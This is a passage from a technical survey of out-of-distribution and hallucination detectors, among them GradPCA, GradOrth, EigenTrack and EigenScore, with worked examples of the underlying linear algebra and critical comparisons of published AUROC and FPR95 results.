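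ViM did little better than chance on the adversarial images in Guille-Escuret and colleagues' tests, possibly because an attacker can change an image's features a great deal without leaving the main directions of the training data. Seleznova and colleagues argue that gradients would be harder to imitate because they have many more dimensions. Their detector, GradPCA, applies PCA to weight gradients.

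### How training on one input affects another

GradPCA relies on a property called neural tangent kernel alignment. Let f(x) be a single output of the network for input x, and let g(x) be its gradient with respect to the weights. To raise f(a) for some input a, a training step changes the weights by a small multiple η of g(a). This also changes the output for any other input b, by approximately

η · g(a)·g(b),

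where g(a)·g(b) is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. If g(a) = (2, 1) and g(b) = (1, 3), the inner product is 5, so a step with η = 0.01 raises f(b) by about 0.05. If g(b) were (−1, 2), the inner product would be zero and the step would hardly affect b.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the table of these inner products for every pair of inputs. Training tends to bring this table into line with the classes, so that a step on one dog photograph strongly affects other dogs but has little effect on horses. In an idealised case, the kernel might look like this:

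| | Dog 1 | Dog 2 | Horse 1 | Horse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog 2 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Horse 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Horse 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

The squared distance between the two dogs' gradients is 10 + 10 − 2 × 10 = 0, so the gradients are identical. The same is true of the horses. The two distinct gradients span at most two dimensions, even if the network has millions of weights and the training set has thousands of dogs and horses. With C classes, the gradients would span at most C dimensions.

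Real gradients vary within each class, so alignment is only approximate. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) offers an intuition for the final layer, where the gradient of a logit with respect to its own weights is the penultimate layer's activations. It describes alignment as high when the classes' average activations are far apart relative to the spread within each class, and low when the averages nearly coincide. Seleznova and colleagues cite several studies that found alignment in well-trained networks, sometimes early in training.

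### The GradPCA algorithm

The covariance matrix of the gradients would be far too large to compute directly. The final layer of a typical ImageNet network has about two million weights, so its covariance matrix would have about four trillion entries. GradPCA avoids this by using only the average gradient of each class:

1. It computes the gradient for each training image, averages the gradients within each class, and subtracts the overall average.
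2. It computes the inner products between these class averages. For ImageNet this gives a table of 1,000 by 1,000, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the huge covariance matrix of the class averages.
3. It keeps enough of the largest eigenvalues to account for 99% of their sum, and converts the eigenvectors back into directions in gradient space.
4. For a new input, it subtracts the overall average from the gradient and computes the share of the remaining length that lies in those directions. It flags the input if the share is too low.

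If the main directions formed the plane in the earlier example, a gradient of (1, 1, −1) would score 0.58. Dividing by the gradient's total length makes the score depend only on the gradient's direction, whereas GradNorm uses only its size.

Computing the class averages takes about as long as one pass through the training data. On one graphics card, it took 2 minutes for CIFAR-10, 10 minutes for CIFAR-100 and 90 minutes for ImageNet. GradPCA then processed about 2,000 to 2,650 images a second on the CIFAR networks but only 103 to 128 on the ImageNet networks. Softmax confidence processed 459 to 475 images a second on the ImageNet networks. Storing the directions for ImageNet takes up to 7.5 GB, though the 99% limit usually discards more than half of them.

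### Gradients that repeat the activations

Much of this expense appears to be unnecessary. In the main tests, GradPCA uses only the weights of the final layer, and it averages the logits to get a single output. If the logit of class k is wₖ·h + bₖ, where h is the vector of penultimate activations, the derivative of the average logit with respect to wₖ is h/C for every class. The gradient is therefore C copies of the same activations, divided by C. (The derivatives for the biases are constant, so they disappear when GradPCA subtracts the average.)

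Repeating a vector does not change the share of its length in each direction, so this version of GradPCA would give exactly the same scores if it applied PCA to the class averages of the activations. That would need no backward pass and at most about 8 MB for ImageNet. The equivalence also means that the extra dimensions of gradient space add no protection against imitation.

Seleznova and colleagues also describe the default as using the highest logit as the output instead of the average. The gradient is then h in the predicted class's position and zero elsewhere, so a forward pass still provides all the information. Igoe and colleagues' objection to GradNorm thus applies to both versions.

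Gradients may be more useful when taken from deeper layers. On CIFAR-10, using gradients from the fourth block of a pretrained ResNet lowered average FPR95 from 20.15% to 10.43%. For a ResNet without pretraining, using the third block lowered it from 36.82% to 19.55%. GradNorm, by contrast, did worse with deeper layers, possibly because it keeps only the gradient's size. Comparing these results with those from activations in the same blocks would show whether the gradients are needed.

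Averaging within classes also discards useful information. On the pretrained CIFAR-10 network, a version that used individual gradients from a batch of images had an FPR95 of 3.00%, but this version is harder to use with many classes.

### When an input is certainly OOD

Seleznova and colleagues prove a theorem that covers activations, gradients and any other features that change continuously with the input. Let h(x) be the features of input x, and let

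S = the average of h(x)h(x)ᵀ over all normal inputs.

This is the covariance matrix without the mean subtracted. Its range is the space spanned by the eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues, like the plane in the example. According to the theorem, if h(x) has any component outside this range, x is certainly OOD, in the sense that a normal input has zero probability of being x or anything sufficiently close to it.

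The proof takes a few steps:

1. Let v be the part of h(x) outside the range. Then vᵀSv = 0.
2. This quantity is also the average of (v·h)² over normal inputs. A square can't be negative, so v·h must be zero for practically all of them.
3. For x itself, v·h(x) is the squared length of v, which is greater than zero. Because the features change continuously, v·h is also above zero for inputs close to x.
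4. If the normal data had any chance of producing inputs that close to x, the average in step 2 would be above zero, which is a contradiction.

In the example, v = (0, 1, −1) for the test vector (1, 1, −1). Its inner product is 0 with every training vector and 2 with the test vector.

A component outside the range proves that an input is OOD, but an input without one isn't necessarily normal, as (10, 5, 5) shows. If the normal features vary in every possible direction, the range is the whole space and the test can't detect anything. The logits of normal images from different classes spread across every dimension, so Seleznova and colleagues consider PCA unsuitable for logits.

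They also prove that, for any detector, there is some source of OOD inputs on which it does no better than random guessing.

### Estimating the main directions

The theorem requires the true covariance over all normal inputs, but a detector has only a sample. If the sample in the example contained only (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0), the estimated range would be a line instead of a plane. The normal vector (0, 1, 1) would then appear certain to be OOD.

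Keeping only the largest eigenvalues can cause the same error even with unlimited data. If the detector kept only the larger of the two non-zero eigenvalues, it would again reject (0, 1, 1) because that vector lies entirely along the discarded direction.

A further theorem allows for some estimation error. Suppose that the true matrix has exactly C non-zero eigenvalues, the smallest of which is λ, and that the estimated matrix differs from it by at most ε in any direction. If the detector keeps C directions, an input is certainly OOD when

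(share of length kept)² < 1 − 2ε/(λ − ε).

With λ = 1, the limit is 0.89 when ε = 0.05 and 0.5 when ε = 0.2. Once ε reaches a third of λ, the limit is zero and the theorem can't be used to identify any input as OOD. More data helps, but slowly, because the bound on the sampling error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

These conditions are hard to verify. Nobody knows ε or λ for a real network, and real features usually vary at least slightly in every direction, so the true matrix may have no zero eigenvalues. GradPCA's class averages also leave out the variation within classes, which adds to the error.

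The theorem explains why the method can work, but the experiments set the threshold from the scores of normal images, so a flagged image isn't guaranteed to be OOD. At the threshold used for FPR95, GradPCA rejects 5% of normal images, whereas a true certificate would reject none.

### GradPCA's results

The main experiments used two networks for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, one with pretraining on a larger dataset and one without. The table gives AUROC for five of the six networks, averaged over six OOD datasets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet.

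| Normal data and network | Softmax | Mahalanobis | GAIA-Z | GradPCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 86.18% | 98.43% | 73.53% | 95.96% |
| CIFAR-10, not pretrained | 90.58% | 90.43% | 97.06% | 92.85% |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 82.13% | 90.71% | 63.97% | 94.01% |
| ImageNet, pretrained | 61.74% | 74.72% | 68.71% | 82.10% |
| ImageNet, not pretrained | 71.51% | 43.59% | 72.72% | 90.22% |

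GradPCA had the highest average AUROC over the six networks. It was also much more consistent than the Mahalanobis distance or GAIA-Z, each of which did very badly on at least one network. Seleznova and colleagues also report that its performance was stable across training runs with different random seeds, and that it came first on a Vision Transformer.

According to the GradPCA paper, the method was among the best three detectors in virtually every setting, but the paper's CIFAR-10 results don't support this. By AUROC, the default version came fourth on the pretrained network and sixth on the other network, where its FPR95 of 36.82% was worse than the energy score's 30.95%.

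The ranking of detectors on ImageNet also depends on the measure. With the pretrained network, GradPCA had the best AUROC of the default detectors, but its FPR95 was 66.22%, worse than the 61.97% for the Mahalanobis distance.

### The effect of pretrained features

Seleznova and colleagues divide detectors into two groups. Regularity-based detectors, such as GradPCA and the Mahalanobis distance, measure how well an input fits the structure of the normal data. Abnormality-based detectors, such as ODIN and GAIA, look for unusual behaviour in the network without modelling that structure.

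Pretraining generally favoured the regularity-based detectors. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 98.43% with pretraining and 90.43% without, while GAIA-Z did worse with pretraining, at 73.53% compared with 97.06% without. A network pretrained on varied images may learn features that give normal data a clearer structure, which would help a detector that models that structure.

The finding concerns only how detectors rank against each other. On ImageNet, GradPCA ranked first by AUROC on the pretrained network and third on the other, even though its AUROC was about eight percentage points lower on the pretrained one. The two networks in each pair also differed in depth (101 and 50 layers for ImageNet), so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

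One sentence in the paper recommends regularity-based detectors for networks without pretraining. It contradicts the results and is probably a mistake.

### GradOrth

GradOrth, an earlier detector, also measures how much of a gradient lies in a set of main directions, but it finds the directions from activations. For ImageNet, it takes ten random training images per class, puts their final-layer inputs in a matrix, and computes its singular values. It keeps the directions that account for 97% of the sum of the squared singular values. For a new input, it projects the gradient of the loss onto these directions and classifies the input as abnormal if the projection is short.

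Seleznova and colleagues object that there is no formal reason why directions from activations should suit gradients. For the final layer, however, *GradOrth* does provide one. As with GradNorm, each row of the weight gradient is the activations multiplied by an error in the output, so the score factorises:

GradOrth = (length of the error) × (length of the activations' projection).

This is similar to GradNorm's formula, but it uses a different measure of length and removes activations outside the main directions. Like GradNorm's, it needs no backward pass.

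Unlike GradPCA, GradOrth doesn't divide the projection's length by the vector's total length. In the plane example, the projection of (2, 1, −1) has length 2, and that of (1, 0.5, 0.5) has length 1.22. If their errors are the same size, GradOrth ranks (2, 1, −1) as more normal, even though it lies outside the plane and the other vector lies in it. GradPCA ranks them the other way, because its shares are 82% for (2, 1, −1) and 100% for (1, 0.5, 0.5).

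GradOrth outperformed ASH and GradNorm in its original tests. On a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, its average FPR95 was 18.57%, compared with 22.73% for the best version of ASH and 40.29% for GradNorm. On CIFAR-100, it was 33.35%, compared with 41.40% for ASH. The ordinary Euclidean length worked best, and a norm of order 0.3, which Igoe and colleagues had found promising for activations, did not improve on it.

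The comparison in Seleznova and colleagues' paper is also an outside test of GradOrth. They wrote their own version because they found no official code. GradOrth's average FPR95 was 34.97% on the ImageNet network without pretraining, slightly better than GradPCA's 36.62%. On the pretrained ImageNet network, GradOrth's average was 95.88%, about what random guessing would give. This suggests that GradOrth's original figures may not carry over to pretrained networks. It doesn't show that those figures were wrong, because the test images and networks differed from those in the original experiments, and the new code may differ too.

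All the results for GradPCA come from its designers. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), a comparison by other researchers, includes GradNorm and simpler detectors based on PCA, but not GradPCA.

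## Eigenvalues of a language model's hidden states

ViM and GradPCA compute principal components from a whole training set. A language model produces hidden states (its layers' outputs) for every token, so a detector can instead examine how they vary within a single response.

*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) tracks the eigenvalues of these hidden states while a model writes its answer, whereas AbnorDetector uses only the last token of the input. Its detector, also called EigenTrack, recognises OOD inputs and, as a separate task, hallucinations. A master's thesis from January 2026, *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026), adds detail and further experiments. The thesis is not independent evidence, because Ettori is EigenTrack's first author and his supervisor is its last author.

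### A matrix for recent tokens

At each step, EigenTrack takes the newest token's hidden states from several layers and joins them into one long list. It stacks the lists for the last N tokens as the rows of a matrix H, computes the singular values sᵢ, and converts them to eigenvalues:

λᵢ = sᵢ²/N.

These are the non-zero eigenvalues of HᵀH/N, a covariance matrix without the mean subtracted. If two consecutive tokens have hidden states (2, 0) and (2, 0), the eigenvalues are 4 and 0. If they have (2, 0) and (0, 2), the eigenvalues are 2 and 2. So a few large eigenvalues mean the hidden states point in similar directions, while equal eigenvalues mean they keep changing direction.

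Ettori typically monitors one block in every three or four, so in a model with 32 blocks, H might include hidden states from eight of them. With 4,096 numbers per hidden state and a window of 30 tokens, H would have 30 rows and 32,768 columns, so at most 30 of the eigenvalues could be above zero.

### What random data would produce

Song and colleagues compared RankFeat's feature maps with the Marchenko–Pastur law, and EigenTrack uses the same law to model noise. Suppose 100 unrelated measurements each have a variance of 1. With unlimited data, all 100 eigenvalues of their covariance matrix would be 1, but with only 400 samples, some measurements appear to vary together by chance, which makes some eigenvalues larger than 1 and others smaller.

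The law describes this spread. For d measurements, N samples and a variance of σ², the eigenvalues of a large random matrix lie approximately between

σ²(1 − √(d/N))² and σ²(1 + √(d/N))².

In the example, √(100/400) is ½, so the range is 0.25 to 2.25. An eigenvalue of 5 would be evidence of a real pattern. Weak patterns can go unnoticed, because a direction needs a true variance above 1.5 before its measured eigenvalue leaves the noise range. (Ettori and colleagues also give a threshold for the true variance that would be 2.25 here, but that is the limit for the measured eigenvalue.)

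The hypothesis behind EigenTrack is that a few strong directions stand out from the noise when a model gives a factual answer to a familiar kind of question. When the model hallucinates or receives an out-of-distribution input, these directions should weaken and the eigenvalues should look more like noise. EigenTrack measures how far the eigenvalues are from the distribution expected for noise, using the KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the eigenvalues would have to move to match that distribution.

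Ettori and colleagues argue that the law suits language models because a step called LayerNorm centres and rescales each hidden state. However, the law also assumes that samples are independent, whereas neighbouring tokens in a text are closely related.

The matrix's shape is also a problem. It has 30 rows and 32,768 columns, so the law predicts that noise would produce 30 non-zero eigenvalues within about 13% of each other. Testing for noise would then be little more than checking whether the eigenvalues are nearly equal, which a simpler feature already measures.

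### Spectral entropy

That feature is spectral entropy. It converts the eigenvalues into shares of their total and measures how evenly the total is spread:

S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = λᵢ/Σⱼ λⱼ.

For eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1, the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the entropy is 0.27 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.87. For eigenvalues of 2, 2 and 2, every share is 1/3 and the entropy is log 3, or 1.10, the highest possible for three eigenvalues.

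| Eigenvalues | Largest eigenvalue | Largest divided by second largest | Spectral entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.87 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 1 | 1.10 |

EigenTrack uses 22 features, including all three in the table, the sum of the five largest eigenvalues and the distances from the Marchenko–Pastur law.

Hallucinated answers from a Llama model with three billion weights had higher entropy than factual ones and were closer to the law, as the hypothesis predicts. But they also had a larger sum of leading eigenvalues. Ettori and colleagues interpret this as variance concentrating in a few directions, which would be the opposite of a flat spectrum.

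A simpler explanation may be that hallucinated answers had larger hidden states overall, which would raise all the eigenvalues, including the leading ones, even if the spectrum were completely flat. This fits the last row of the table, where the median eigenvalue was also higher for hallucinated answers.

The thesis's survey of earlier research says that normal activations resemble noise and that failures produce eigenvalues outside the noise range, but its chapter on EigenTrack says the reverse. EigenTrack learns from labelled examples which values are suspicious, so this inconsistency doesn't invalidate the test results, but it does make good results weak support for the theory.

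### Reading the features over time

A small recurrent network processes the features in order. After each step it updates 16 numbers that summarise the features so far, and uses them to estimate the probability that something is wrong. Ettori and colleagues tried three designs, and the best was the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which learns how much of the old summary to keep at each step. On the Llama model with seven billion weights (7B), the GRU's AUROC for hallucinations was 89.4%, compared with 85.3% for the simplest design.

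The EigenTrack paper attributes much of the method's success to following changes over time, but all three of its classifier designs are recurrent. Testing this would require giving the same features to a classifier that ignores their order, for example by averaging each feature over the response.

Ettori and colleagues also trained the GRU on every combination of three features. On Llama 7B, the best combination had an AUROC of 78.9% and the worst 69.8%. The best combinations tended to include the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law, the leading eigenvalues and the gaps between eigenvalues. They conclude that a compact set of features is enough, but the best three features had an AUROC 10.5 percentage points lower than all 22.

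### Abnormal inputs and wrong answers

Detecting abnormal inputs is a different problem from detecting wrong answers, because a model can give a false answer to an ordinary question or a correct answer to one unlike anything in its training data. EigenTrack uses the same features for both problems but trains and tests a separate detector for each.

The hallucination test uses HaluEval, a collection based on question-and-answer passages. The tested model receives a passage with either the matching question or an unrelated one written by a larger Llama model. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026), a shorter summary of the research, reports that half the questions are replaced and that the passages do not contain the answers to the replacements. Another language model then judges whether the response is a hallucination.

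| Detector | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenTrack | 84.2% | 86.1% | 89.4% |
| LapEigvals | 78.5% | 81.9% | 87.1% |
| HaloScope | 82.0% | 82.7% | 86.1% |
| EigenScore | 75.3% | 83.1% | 81.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 73.9% | 80.4% | 80.9% |

The figures are AUROC scores. LapEigvals uses eigenvalues computed from attention, HaloScope learns from unlabelled responses, and the last two methods compare several answers to the same question. On four other models, EigenTrack's AUROC ranged from 82.4% for Qwen 1.8B to 94.1% for LLaVa 7B, which accepts images as well as text.

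The test does not cleanly separate wrong answers from abnormal inputs. Most of its hallucinations are presumably answers to questions that don't fit the passage, so a detector could score well by picking up the mismatch rather than the false answer. A stricter test would compare true and false answers to questions that do fit the passage.

The same problem affects the evidence for early warning. In the thesis, AUROC starts near chance, rises most between the eighth and sixteenth tokens, and hardly improves after the thirty-second. Ettori concludes that the detector can detect a hallucination before it appears in the text. But every new token attends to the whole prompt, so a mismatch between the passage and the question could also affect the hidden states from the start.

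### Everyday questions and legal text

For OOD detection, the normal inputs are general questions from WebQuestions, and the OOD inputs are European Union legal texts from EurLex.

| Detector | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenTrack | 85.5% | 89.2% | 92.4% |
| Cosine distance | 81.9% | 87.7% | 92.0% |
| Energy | 83.2% | 85.2% | 89.0% |
| ODIN | 80.1% | 84.2% | 92.1% |
| Softmax confidence | 70.1% | 71.0% | 72.0% |

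These figures are also AUROC. EigenTrack had the highest value for each model, but it led ODIN by only 0.3 percentage points on the largest one. It also had a considerable advantage, because its classifier trained on labelled examples from EurLex while the other detectors had no OOD examples. Ettori and colleagues call the comparison fair because AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which removes one source of unfairness but not the difference in training data.

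Topic alone could explain the result. A classifier based only on legal vocabulary would probably separate everyday questions from EU law very well, just as wording alone was mostly enough to recognise the harmful prompts in Wang and colleagues' tests. Because the experiment used only one OOD source, it can't show whether EigenTrack detects unfamiliar inputs in general or just legal ones.

It is also doubtful that EurLex is OOD for these models. Ettori and colleagues say that its questions were not in the models' training data, but give no evidence. EU law is freely available online, so the models were probably trained on some of it.

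Response length could also affect the results. A response of 10 tokens has at most 10 non-zero eigenvalues, which limits its spectral entropy to 2.30, while a full window of 30 tokens can reach 3.40. If legal questions lead to longer responses, entropy could rise for that reason alone. The recurrent network might also infer the length from the number of steps. The thesis warns that spectral detectors need careful control of sequence length to avoid mistaking harmless changes of style for hallucinations, but its main tests do not match the two groups by topic, length or style.

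The EigenTrack paper says that LLaVa received the same questions as the other models, paired with photographs, but the thesis says that LLaVa described a photograph for the normal inputs and answered a EurLex question for the OOD ones. If the thesis is right, LLaVa's AUROC of 95.8%, the highest in the OOD tests, may largely reflect the difference between describing a picture and answering a legal question.

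### The experiments added in the thesis

The thesis repeats the main AUROC tables and extends the experiments on early detection and window length from one Llama model to all seven models. The window-length experiment uses a fifth of the hallucination data. Short windows gave a higher AUROC but took longer, because the detector had to process more of them. Windows of 25 to 50 tokens were a good compromise, with an AUROC above 88% for most models and less than 10 milliseconds of computing time.

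Both use the same kind of hallucination data as before, so neither addresses the mismatched questions. The thesis also adds no new OOD source. All available results for EigenTrack come from Ettori and his co-authors.

### Disagreement between answers

EigenScore also uses eigenvalues of hidden states, but it measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary. In *INSIDE*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) ask a model each question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who designed PRO.) They assume that the answers will be similar if the model has learned the correct one and varied if it hasn't.

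For each answer, they take the hidden state of the last token in a middle layer and centre its numbers around zero. They then compute the inner product of every pair of answers, which gives a table with one row and one column per answer. The score is

EigenScore = (1/K) Σᵢ log(λᵢ + α),

where K is the number of answers, λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table, and α = 0.001 prevents the logarithm of zero. A higher score means more disagreement.

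Suppose there are three answers and each centred hidden state has a squared length of 2.

| Answers | Inner product of each pair | Eigenvalues | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 2 | 6, 0, 0 | −4.01 |
| Similar | 1 | 4, 1, 1 | 0.46 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 0.69 |

The last two rows have the same eigenvalues as the spectral entropy examples, but here they describe three answers instead of a window of tokens. EigenScore does not compare the question with normal data, so an unfamiliar question gets a low score if the answers agree. A false answer also gets a low score if the model repeats it every time.

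Chen and colleagues try to reduce this second problem by limiting the most extreme 0.2% of activations at each end, which they expect to make the model less overconfident. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages, this raised AUROC only from 79.3% to 80.4%.

The main tests measured how well each score distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. The table gives the AUROC for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

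| Score | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 80.4% | 81.5% | 76.5% | 82.7% |
| Similarity of wording | 74.8% | 74.9% | 73.8% | 82.6% |
| Perplexity | 64.1% | 57.5% | 74.0% | 83.6% |
| Energy | 51.7% | 45.1% | 64.3% | 66.8% |

Perplexity measures how improbable the words in an answer are under the model that generated it. EigenScore was clearly best on CoQA and SQuAD, but perplexity, computed from a single answer, did slightly better on TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long.

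Energy separated legal text from everyday questions reasonably well in Ettori and colleagues' tests, with an AUROC of 83.2% to 89.0%. Here it was close to chance on CoQA and worse than chance on SQuAD. Although the two studies used different models and data, a score can evidently detect unusual inputs without detecting wrong answers.

EigenScore takes a lot of compute because the model has to write every answer in full. Its performance also depends on the settings. It fell sharply when Chen and colleagues increased the randomness too far, and hidden states from the first or last layers worked much worse than those from the middle. Later versions don't always use the settings that worked best. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, uses the last available layer by default and averages the hidden states over each answer's tokens, which Chen and colleagues also found to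 work less well.

### Simpler alternatives

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared EigenScore with measures that need no access to the network. On several datasets, the average length of several answers detected hallucinations at least as well as EigenScore. On a Llama model, EigenScore had an average AUROC of 74.7% over three datasets, compared with 78.4% for perplexity. Length can be a useful warning sign, but a detector that mainly measures length might fail when a user asks for a short answer or a detailed one.

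The simplest alternative that uses the same kind of information is a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) trained such classifiers on single layers of three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each model read a true or false answer from the dataset instead of writing its own, and the classifier used the hidden state at the answer's last token. The table shows the range of AUROC over the three models.

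| Dataset | Linear classifier | EigenScore | Spread of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.4–91.5% | 43.3–52.5% | 48.9–60.3% |
| HaluEval | 99.7–99.8% | 43.9–52.9% | 86.6–94.1% |
| FEVER | 92.1–96.0% | 49.7–52.7% | 58.0–68.6% |
| Simple invented facts test | 99.8–100% | 48.9–52.8% | 63.9–77.4% |

EigenScore could not reliably distinguish true answers from false ones in this test, because it samples new answers from the question and never uses the supplied one. When the same question appears once with a true answer and once with a false one, both should get about the same score, which gives an AUROC near 50%. Aiersilan acknowledges that the low figures come from this design and do not show a general weakness of EigenScore.

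The linear classifier's figures are probably somewhat too high. They come from the best layer for each dataset, with only about 80 test items, and each classifier was trained and tested on the same dataset. On HaluEval, where a language model wrote the false answers, a classifier could also learn to recognise that model's writing style.

The method in the last column needs no training. It measures, in one of three blocks, how evenly the last token's attention is spread over the text. The first block worked best on HaluEval. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. Length could also explain the result, since attention can spread over more tokens in a longer text.

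Aiersilan did not test EigenTrack, and the results aren't directly comparable because EigenTrack monitors answers that the model writes itself. But EigenTrack also trains on labelled examples and reduces tens of thousands of activations per token to 22 features. Its tests don't include a linear classifier trained on the same hidden states and labels, so they can't show whether the eigenvalues improve detection or discard useful information, as AbnorDetector's counts did.

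## The detectors compared on the same tests

Detector designers usually choose the networks, OOD datasets and rival detectors for their own tests, so results from different papers are hard to compare. OpenOOD, the platform on which Chen and colleagues tested ODIN and PRO, standardizes these choices for image classifiers. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses it to compare about 40 methods, including ODIN, GradNorm, RankFeat, Gram matrices and ViM.

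### Near-OOD and far-OOD images

Zhang and colleagues looked at more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of test data. Their platform has four sets of normal data, each with fixed groups of near-OOD and far-OOD datasets.

For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which also show everyday objects. The far-OOD images are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The groups for CIFAR-100 are the same, with CIFAR-10 in place of CIFAR-100. ImageNet has so many classes that its OOD datasets are hard to divide by content. Zhang and colleagues instead divided them by how well existing detectors did on them, so the large gap between near and far results on ImageNet is partly due to how the groups were chosen.

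The benchmark excludes the shrunk LSUN and TinyImageNet images from ODIN's original tests because their obvious artefacts make detection trivial. Designers must tune any adjustable settings on a separate validation set, whose OOD images show different classes from those in the test. This is fairer than tuning on the test images, but the validation images still come from some of the same collections as the test images (TinyImageNet for CIFAR and OpenImage-O for ImageNet). An engineer with no OOD examples might get worse results.

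The table gives AUROC, with near-OOD first and far-OOD second. The network was a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for the other three.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.03%, 90.73% | 80.27%, 77.76% | 83.34%, 90.13% | 76.02%, 85.23% |
| ODIN | 82.87%, 87.96% | 79.90%, 79.28% | 80.27%, 91.71% | 74.75%, 89.47% |
| GradNorm | 54.90%, 57.55% | 70.13%, 69.14% | 72.75%, 84.26% | 72.96%, 90.25% |
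| Gram matrices | 58.66%, 71.73% | 51.66%, 73.36% | 67.67%, 71.19% | 61.70%, 79.71% |
| RankFeat | 79.46%, 75.87% | 61.88%, 67.10% | 56.92%, 38.22% | 50.99%, 53.93% |
| ViM | 88.68%, 93.48% | 74.98%, 81.70% | 78.68%, 91.26% | 72.08%, 92.68% |

The five detectors below softmax give 20 near-OOD results, and only ViM's on CIFAR-10 beats plain softmax confidence, by 0.65 percentage points. On far-OOD images, eight of the 20 results beat softmax: four from ViM, three from ODIN and one from GradNorm. The GradNorm result is on ImageNet, the normal data its designers used for their main test.

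Near-OOD images are hard to detect, as measured by FPR95, the percentage of OOD images a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal images. *RankOOD* reports CIFAR-10 rates of 44.84% for ViM, 48.17% for softmax, 76.19% for ODIN and 94.72% for GradNorm. GradNorm's rate is about what random guessing would give.

Zhang and colleagues found that detectors with better far-OOD results on ImageNet generally had better near-OOD results too, but that progress on near-OOD images had been slower. They suggested that designers have mostly developed and tested their methods on far-OOD data. No method was consistently best across the four sets of normal data.

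An overall ranking can hide this difference. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* ranks more than 20 detectors by their average AUROC over all the OOD datasets. ViM came second on CIFAR-10 and eleventh on CIFAR-100. Both averages cover four far-OOD datasets and only two near-OOD ones, so they favour detectors that are good at far-OOD detection, the easier task.

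### Several papers, one experiment

These results have less independent support than they seem to. For the detectors in the table, the AUROC figures in *An Information-Theoretic Framework* and the near-OOD AUROC figures in *RankOOD* match those of Zhang and colleagues to two decimal places, including the variation between training runs. (A column in *RankOOD* headed "TinyImageNet" contains the ImageNet-200 figures.) RankFeat's poor AUROCs in all three papers therefore count as one experiment.

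The same is true of the other detectors in the main CIFAR comparison for NAC-UE, which uses neuron activation coverage. Liu, Tian and colleagues report averages for them that equal OpenOOD's far-OOD figures. The table shows FPR95, with AUROC in brackets.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 57.62% (87.96%) | 58.86% (79.28%) |
| Gram matrices | 72.34% (71.73%) | 64.44% (73.36%) |
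| ViM | 25.05% (93.48%) | 50.74% (81.70%) |
| NAC-UE | 18.31% (94.60%) | 40.14% (86.98%) |

NAC-UE is clearly ahead, but only figures from its designers, Liu, Tian and colleagues, support this, and the comparison includes no near-OOD images. Its AUROC of 73.05% on scene images, with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, suggests that it could have trouble with near-OOD images. The designers also chose its settings using OpenOOD's validation data, as the platform allows.

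NAC-UE's advantage extends beyond networks trained in the ordinary way. On ImageNet, it was also tested on three networks whose training methods were designed to help OOD detection, each with its own detector. Replacing those detectors with NAC-UE raised the average AUROC from 83.94% to 93.90%, from 90.00% to 93.28% and from 85.51% to 94.61%.

The results for individual datasets help explain the low averages for Gram matrices. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, their AUROC was 95.55% on house numbers, higher than NAC-UE's 92.40%, but 46.38% on scenes. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, Sastry and Oore reported an FPR95 of 2.4% on house numbers for a ResNet, while the OpenOOD figure is 33.91%, with a standard deviation of 17.35 percentage points over three training runs. An engineer can't rely on a published figure for a similar network when results vary this much between runs.

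### Convolutional networks and Transformers

Liu, Tian and colleagues also tested detectors on two ImageNet networks, a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer. Averaging their AUROC figures over the three far-OOD datasets gives these results:

| Detector | ResNet-50 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| NAC-UE | 95.29% | 93.16% |
| ViM | 92.68% | 92.84% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 74.25% | 92.60% |
| ReAct | 93.67% | 85.69% |
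| ASH | 95.74% | 51.55% |

ASH was the best detector on the ResNet but close to chance on the Transformer, while the Mahalanobis distance improved by 18 percentage points from the ResNet to the Transformer. NAC-UE and ViM did well on both, but NAC-UE used 50,000 training images to build its histograms for the Transformer and 1,000 for the ResNet.

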